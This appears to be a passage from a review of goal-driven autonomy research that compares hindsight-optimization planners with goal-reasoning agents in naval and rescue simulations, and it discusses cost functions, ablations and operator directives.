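Both studies used hindsight optimization, a method that Yoon, Fern, Givan and Kambhampati introduced to planning research in 2008. An agent that does not know where the submarines are would need a great deal of computation to plan for every possibility at once. Hindsight optimization replaces that problem with many easier ones.

1. The agent samples N possible worlds from its belief state. Each sample settles where every submarine is and how every later chance event will turn out.
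2. It takes one of the actions open to it now and applies that action in each sampled world.
3. In each world, it finds the cheapest way to continue, up to a horizon of H steps. An ordinary planner can do this, because nothing in a sampled world is uncertain.
4. It averages the costs over the N worlds, then does the same for every other action.
5. It carries out the action with the lowest average, observes the result, updates its belief state and starts again.

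The score for an action a is therefore

Q(a) = (1/N) Σ [c(sᵢ, a) + V(sᵢ′)]

where sᵢ is the i-th sampled world, c(sᵢ, a) is the immediate cost of the action there, and V(sᵢ′) is the cost of the cheapest continuation from the state that results.

Suppose the agent samples two worlds. In one, a submarine is about to hit a cargo ship, and a hit costs 20 in McKenney and Ruml's test. In the other, there is no submarine. Staying still costs 20 in the first world and 0 in the second, for a mean of 10. Moving next to the cargo ship prevents the attack and costs 1 in both worlds, for a mean of 1. The agent seems to have formed the goal of protecting the cargo ship, but it moves only because moving has the lower mean cost.

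If the submarine is present in a share p of the worlds, moving has the lower expected loss when 20p > 1, that is, when p is above 5 percent. Averaging over the worlds therefore avoids GATAR's risk of acting only on the most likely explanation.

The method also has a systematic flaw. *What type of inference is planning?* (2024) explains that the planner sees the future of each sampled world in advance, so it can make better choices than an agent that learns the same facts as they happen. Its estimate of what it can achieve is therefore too optimistic. In terms of cost,

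mean over worlds of (cost of the best plan for each world) ≤ cost of the best single plan, averaged over worlds

The difference matters most when the agent needs information. Suppose a submarine will soon attack one of two cargo ships, each with probability 1/2. The agent can scout, which carries a penalty of 3 points and reveals the submarine in time to stop it. Or it can wait, then move to one of the ships for a penalty of 1 point. Hindsight optimization plans for each sampled world as if the target were known, so waiting appears to carry a penalty of only 1, and the method chooses to wait. In reality the agent would have to guess. If losing a ship carries a penalty of 20, the expected penalty for waiting is 1 + 0.5 × 20 = 11, compared with 3 for scouting. More samples would not help, and Paredes and Ruml acknowledge that the method may never converge on the best action.

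### Harvester World

Paredes and Ruml built a small grid game, Harvester World, to reproduce the three scenarios that Klenk and colleagues had run in Battle of Survival. The agent controls a harvester and a defender. It earns 50 points for each load of food it brings to base, loses 1 for each move, and loses 10 whenever the harvester shares a cell with the enemy.

In the resource test, the harvester set out for food seven cells from its base, found some only four cells from the base, and took that home instead. In the exploration test, it gave up on food it could not reach and went for the other supply. Nobody had written a rule for dropping a goal. Once the harvester had found the obstacles, no plan to get to the unreachable food would have raised its score.

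The escort test is the most interesting of the three because, in one example, the agent sent the defender out with the harvester before any enemy had appeared. A GDA agent would have had to detect a discrepancy first, whereas a hindsight planner only has to sample worlds that contain an enemy. However, Paredes and Ruml had given the agent the exact rule by which the enemy moved, which helped it a good deal.

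Paredes and Ruml ran the resource and exploration tests once each and the escort test ten times. They did not run ARTUE or any other agent for comparison. Their tests show that a planner can produce this kind of behavior, but not that it does so better than an agent with a goal-setting component.

### Navy Defense

McKenney and Ruml's test was larger and closer to the TAO Sandbox. In their game, Navy Defense, one Navy ship protects cargo ships on fixed rectangular routes from hidden submarines that try to intercept them. At each step, the agent keeps the Navy ship still or moves it one cell, and the ship then damages every submarine within one cell, including diagonally. Its sonar has the same range. The agent knows the maximum possible number of submarines but not the actual number.

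Every vessel sinks after two hits. The agent tries to minimize the sum of these costs:

| Event | Cost |
|---|---|
| The Navy ship moves one cell | 1 |
| The Navy ship takes a hit and survives | 10 |
| The Navy ship sinks | 40 |
| A cargo ship takes a hit and survives | 20 |
| A cargo ship sinks | 80 |

The agent's model of the enemy was plausible but wrong. In the model, a submarine picks a cargo ship at random and hunts it until the ship sinks. The submarines in fact switched to whichever cargo ship they could intercept sooner.

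McKenney and Ruml generated 200 random worlds, each a 7-by-7 grid with four cargo ships and one to three submarines. Every agent played each world three times for 30 steps, with the same random seeds as the other agents. The hindsight agent sampled 30 worlds before each move and used a horizon of five steps.

| Agent | How it chose its moves |
|---|---|
| Static | Never moved |
| Random | Picked an action at random |
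| Patrol | Followed a fixed rectangle, clockwise in one version and counterclockwise in another |
| Reactive | Patrolled in the same two ways, but went to protect a nearby cargo ship after an attack and patrolled from there |
| Paranoid | Used hindsight optimization but never updated its beliefs |
| Hindsight | Used hindsight optimization and updated its beliefs |
| Omniscient | Used the same planner but could see every submarine |

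Omniscient, which can see everything, had the lowest average cost, as expected. Hindsight came second and Paranoid third. Reactive, Static, Random and Patrol all had much higher average costs. The direction of the patrol made almost no difference.

Paranoid's result is the most informative about GDA. This agent never learned from what it saw, so it had no equivalent of discrepancy detection or explanation. It still did much better than Reactive, which changed course in response to attacks. In this game, planning against imagined submarines worked better than a simple rule for responding to real ones. Adding belief updates improved the agent's results further.

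The hindsight agent also began to patrol, although nobody had programmed it to. This was probably because the submarines kept away from the Navy ship's sonar, so the ship could protect a stretch of a route by being near it. The most useful position for the ship changed as the cargo ships moved around the grid.

In another example, the agent believed that there were no submarines and stayed still to avoid the penalty for moving. Submarines then attacked both cargo ships at the same time, and the agent revised its beliefs and what it was trying to do. ARTUE would have needed a discrepancy, an explanation and a principle to make this switch. The hindsight agent needed only new samples, which now included submarines.

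### What removing a component can prove

Molineaux and colleagues supported their design with an ablation in which ARTUE did worse without its goal reasoning. McKenney and Ruml reply that an engine also stops working if someone removes its carburetor, but this does not prove that engines need carburetors, because fuel injection or an electric motor might be better.

An ablation shows that one design depends on one of its parts. The other parts were built to work with the missing one, so the ablated agent is usually a poor example of what a different design could do. The same criticism applies to the Tactical Battle Manager, which beat versions of itself with simplified components. Those trials are good evidence that its goal manager and discrepancy detector were useful to it, but they give little information about an air-combat agent with a better planner and no goal manager.

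The analogy doesn't show that the alternative is better, either. That would require building both systems and comparing them. McKenney and Ruml expect a full planner to do better than a ranking of goals that experts have tuned by hand, but they did not test this, because ARTUE never played Navy Defense.

Patrol and Reactive, which stood in for PLAN1 and REPLAN, were also weak baselines. REPLAN could make a new plan after a surprise, while Reactive followed a short hand-written rule, so beating Reactive is less of an achievement. A fair comparison would give ARTUE principles for Navy Defense, written by someone who knew the game well, and run both agents on the same 200 worlds.

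### How far the planner's success extends

Navy Defense has 49 cells and five possible actions at each step, and unlike the TAO Sandbox, it pauses while the agent plans. With a horizon of five steps after the first action, each first action has 5⁵ = 3,125 possible continuations. Five first actions and 30 sampled worlds bring the total to about 470,000 sequences per move. A horizon of ten steps would raise it to nearly 1.5 billion. McKenney and Ruml's planner skips many of these by discarding plans that already score too poorly and by reusing earlier results, but the number still grows very quickly with the horizon.

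Paredes and Ruml concede that a single planner may not cope with huge tasks, such as those of emergency responders and battalion commanders. They suggest using several planners at different levels of detail, though they had not built such a system. In the simplest version, a high-level planner produces steps such as "rescue survivors" and "treat wounded", and a lower-level planner takes each step as a goal. Like Soar's goal hierarchies, this would keep every goal linked to the overall objective.

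The planner also can't prepare for anything that its sampling leaves out. In Navy Defense, its samples can place a submarine in any cell but can't include a mine, because the game has no mines. In the exploration test, Paredes and Ruml left obstacle locations out of the sampling for simplicity, so the agent discovered obstacles by running into them. ARTUE's experts had to foresee each type of situation that called for a goal, while someone who builds a hindsight agent still has to foresee what kinds of things might exist and how they behave.

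### Replies from goal reasoning researchers

Aha argues against complete goal hierarchies on the grounds that nobody can specify the right goal for every situation in a rich environment. This could serve as a reply to Paredes and Ruml, though Aha does not answer them directly. But a cost function doesn't require a list of goals, because it assigns values to events and leaves the planner to work out what to do about them. In Navy Defense, the positions of one Navy ship and three submarines alone allow 49⁴, or nearly 5.8 million, combinations, and McKenney and Ruml covered all of them with five costs. Aha's argument would be stronger for a mission in which the designer could not list the events that matter.

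Cardona-Rivera, Gardone and colleagues, two of whom work at NRL, reply most directly to this objection in *Re-examining the Planning Basis of Goal-driven Autonomy Problems*. They ask whether there are GDA problems that can't be turned into planning problems. They also admit that researchers in the field can't yet say precisely what a GDA problem is or which features of a task call for GDA. They propose separating closed problems, in which someone has already supplied the goals, from open ones, in which the agent must still work out which goals need solving.

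Their example is an adventure game in which nothing is hidden and every action has a certain outcome. A character asks the player to fetch an object, and the player acquires a new goal. Uncertainty plays no part in this, so hindsight optimization has nothing to sample. Cardona-Rivera and colleagues represent the change as a rule r that deletes some goals and adds others. If the rule's conditions hold, the agent's goals change from g to

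g′ = (g \ del(r)) ∪ add(r)

A defender of the single objective could reply that the designer need only penalize the agent for every request it leaves unmet. The planner would then fetch the object when that was worth the effort. Cardona-Rivera and colleagues do not prove that some problems cannot be translated this way, and they report no experiment. Their rule is also riskier for a mission, because it removes the operator's goal if del(r) contains that goal and add(r) does not, whereas a penalty stays in force until someone changes it.

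*The Problem with Problems* (Cox, 2020) makes a different criticism of planning. A conventional planner is given a goal, such as putting a roof on a house, without the reason anyone wants it. If circumstances change, it keeps adapting its plan to reach the same goal. It has no basis for judging whether that goal still matters, and people have to point out any new problem. Cox's alternative is the method used in the mine-clearance agents.

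Penalties in the planner's objective answer part of this objection. Penalizing rain damage puts the reason for the roof into the objective, so the planner will put the roof on when rain is likely and leave it off when the house is empty and about to be demolished. But the agent can justify its choice only by comparing total penalties. An officer who asks why an escort has left its station would learn more from "I inferred a submarine to the north" than from an average penalty of 6.2 against 7.9, and could more easily spot a mistake.

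### Goal formation inside a planner

Some of the original researchers have since moved partway toward the objection. Rizzo, Muñoz-Avila and Aha (2026), in *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle*, use one HTN planner both to form goals and to plan for them. However, their agent has no single cost function, and designers still write the methods it uses to form goals.

In one simulation, a boat searches the coasts of nine islands for 18 tsunami survivors and carries them to its base, at most two at a time. Waves can knock people off the boat. The planner checks its rules in a fixed order: a full boat goes to the base, a boat that knows where survivors are goes to the nearest one, and a boat that reaches the base with people still missing resumes the search. Each of these goals comes from breaking down the overall search-and-rescue task, so the designers have restored the link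 between goals and mission that GDA removed.

The experiment compared this agent with one that lacked the rule about missing people, averaging 100 simulations for each condition. With unlimited time, the agent with the rule saved many more people when waves covered at least 10 percent of the grid, but took longer. With a limit of 1,000 steps, the two agents saved almost the same share of people, and the rule helped slightly only when waves covered 30 or 40 percent of the grid.

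This is another ablation, and the effect of the time limit gives some support to McKenney and Ruml. Going back for a missing person was valuable when there was plenty of time but nearly worthless when time was short. The rule ignores the time left, so the agent would go back even if the search would take the last 80 steps and have a 30 percent chance of finding one person, while surveying a new coast would take as long and probably find two. A planner with a penalty for each person left behind could compare the two options.

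*R-HTN* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) takes almost the opposite approach to priorities. Its agents have directives, such as "avoid any red zone", that override even the user's orders. Before each action, the agent checks whether its current state violates a directive and whether the action would lead to a state that does. If it finds a problem, one version of the agent stops and waits for a new command, and the other looks for another way to do its task. Neither version violated a directive in the trials.

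The simulated world made this easier, because red zones in the drone scenario moved but never appeared on top of a drone, and there was always a gap between them. Even so, a directive protects the operator in a way that a cost doesn't. If entering a red zone costs 5 points and the detour takes 8 moves at 1 point each, an agent that minimizes cost flies through the zone. An agent with a directive takes the detour however long it is. The directive is just as rigid when an exception would be right. For example, a directive never to risk the ship would rule out risking it to save the cargo.

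### Every priority needs a price

An agent that minimizes a single cost function supplied from outside has no self-generated goal that could compete with its mission. Sheltering, patrolling and hunting submarines are only steps in a plan to reduce the total cost, and the agent stops doing them when they no longer reduce it. It needs no separate rule for resuming the voyage after a rescue, whereas T-ARTUE had to learn one.

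Costs can also handle the case that defeated ARTUE's ranking, in which a ship carrying vaccines diverts to help a crew that already has help. Suppose that losing the crew costs 500 points and that the rescue would delay the ship by four hours. Each hour of delay costs 10 points with ordinary cargo and 200 with vaccines. If nobody else is near, the crew has a 90 percent chance of dying without the ship's help, so a successful rescue is worth 450. If another vessel is alongside, the chance is 5 percent and the rescue is worth 25. (All these figures are illustrative.)

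| Situation | Ordinary cargo (delay costs 40) | Vaccines (delay costs 800) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody else can help | Rescue | Continue |
| Another vessel is alongside | Continue | Continue |

The agent gets all four answers from the same few numbers, and an operator can change the mission by changing one of those numbers. A ranking would need a separate rule for each exception.

But under the top right answer, the ship leaves a crew to drown, which is correct only because the loss is valued at 500. If the operator would value it at 5,000, the rescue is worth 4,500 and the ship should turn back even with vaccines aboard. The rescue would also be worth 250 when another vessel is alongside, so a ship with ordinary cargo would go to help there too. The designer can't adjust one decision without affecting others, and has to ask whether the operator would accept all of them.

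McKenney and Ruml discuss a harder case, in which the ship should sacrifice itself. Suppose there is one step left, and either the Navy ship or a cargo ship will sink. Losing the Navy ship costs 40 and losing the cargo ship costs 80, so the agent should give up its own ship. Earlier in the mission, it also has to consider the cargo ships that it could still protect. If F is the expected cost of the further losses that would follow without the Navy ship, the sacrifice is worthwhile only when

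40 + F < 80

Sinking an undamaged cargo ship carries a total penalty of 100, with 20 for the first hit and 80 for the second. The sacrifice is therefore a mistake if it raises the chance of one such loss by more than 40 percentage points. McKenney and Ruml leave this judgment to the planner, but their planner searches only five steps beyond its next action. If the other cargo ships would come under attack ten steps later, it would treat F as zero and sacrifice the Navy ship too readily, even with the correct penalties.

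A planner that minimizes a cost function ignores anything the function leaves out. In Navy Defense, the ship damages every submarine in range, and all of them are hostile. If the same agent met a neutral submarine, its cost function would include no penalty for attacking it. If the designer left rescue out of the cost function in Iceberg, the ship would sail past the sinking vessel, as it would have in ARTUE if the relevant principle were missing. A limit such as the risk budget in Wilson and Aha's model would also become a term in the cost function, and the agent would exceed it whenever the gain was large enough, unless the designer kept it as a separate constraint.

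The Navy Defense trials could not have revealed a wrong penalty, because McKenney and Ruml scored the agents with the same penalties that the hindsight agent was minimizing. Suppose the officers responsible for the ship would set the penalty for losing it at 150, since it has a crew. In the last-step case, the agent would sacrifice the ship and improve its score by 40 points, but by the officers' values it would have accepted a loss of 150 to avoid a loss of 80. To detect this, the experimenters would have to collect the officers' judgments separately, withhold them from the agent, and check its decisions against them in situations where the two sets of penalties would lead to different decisions.
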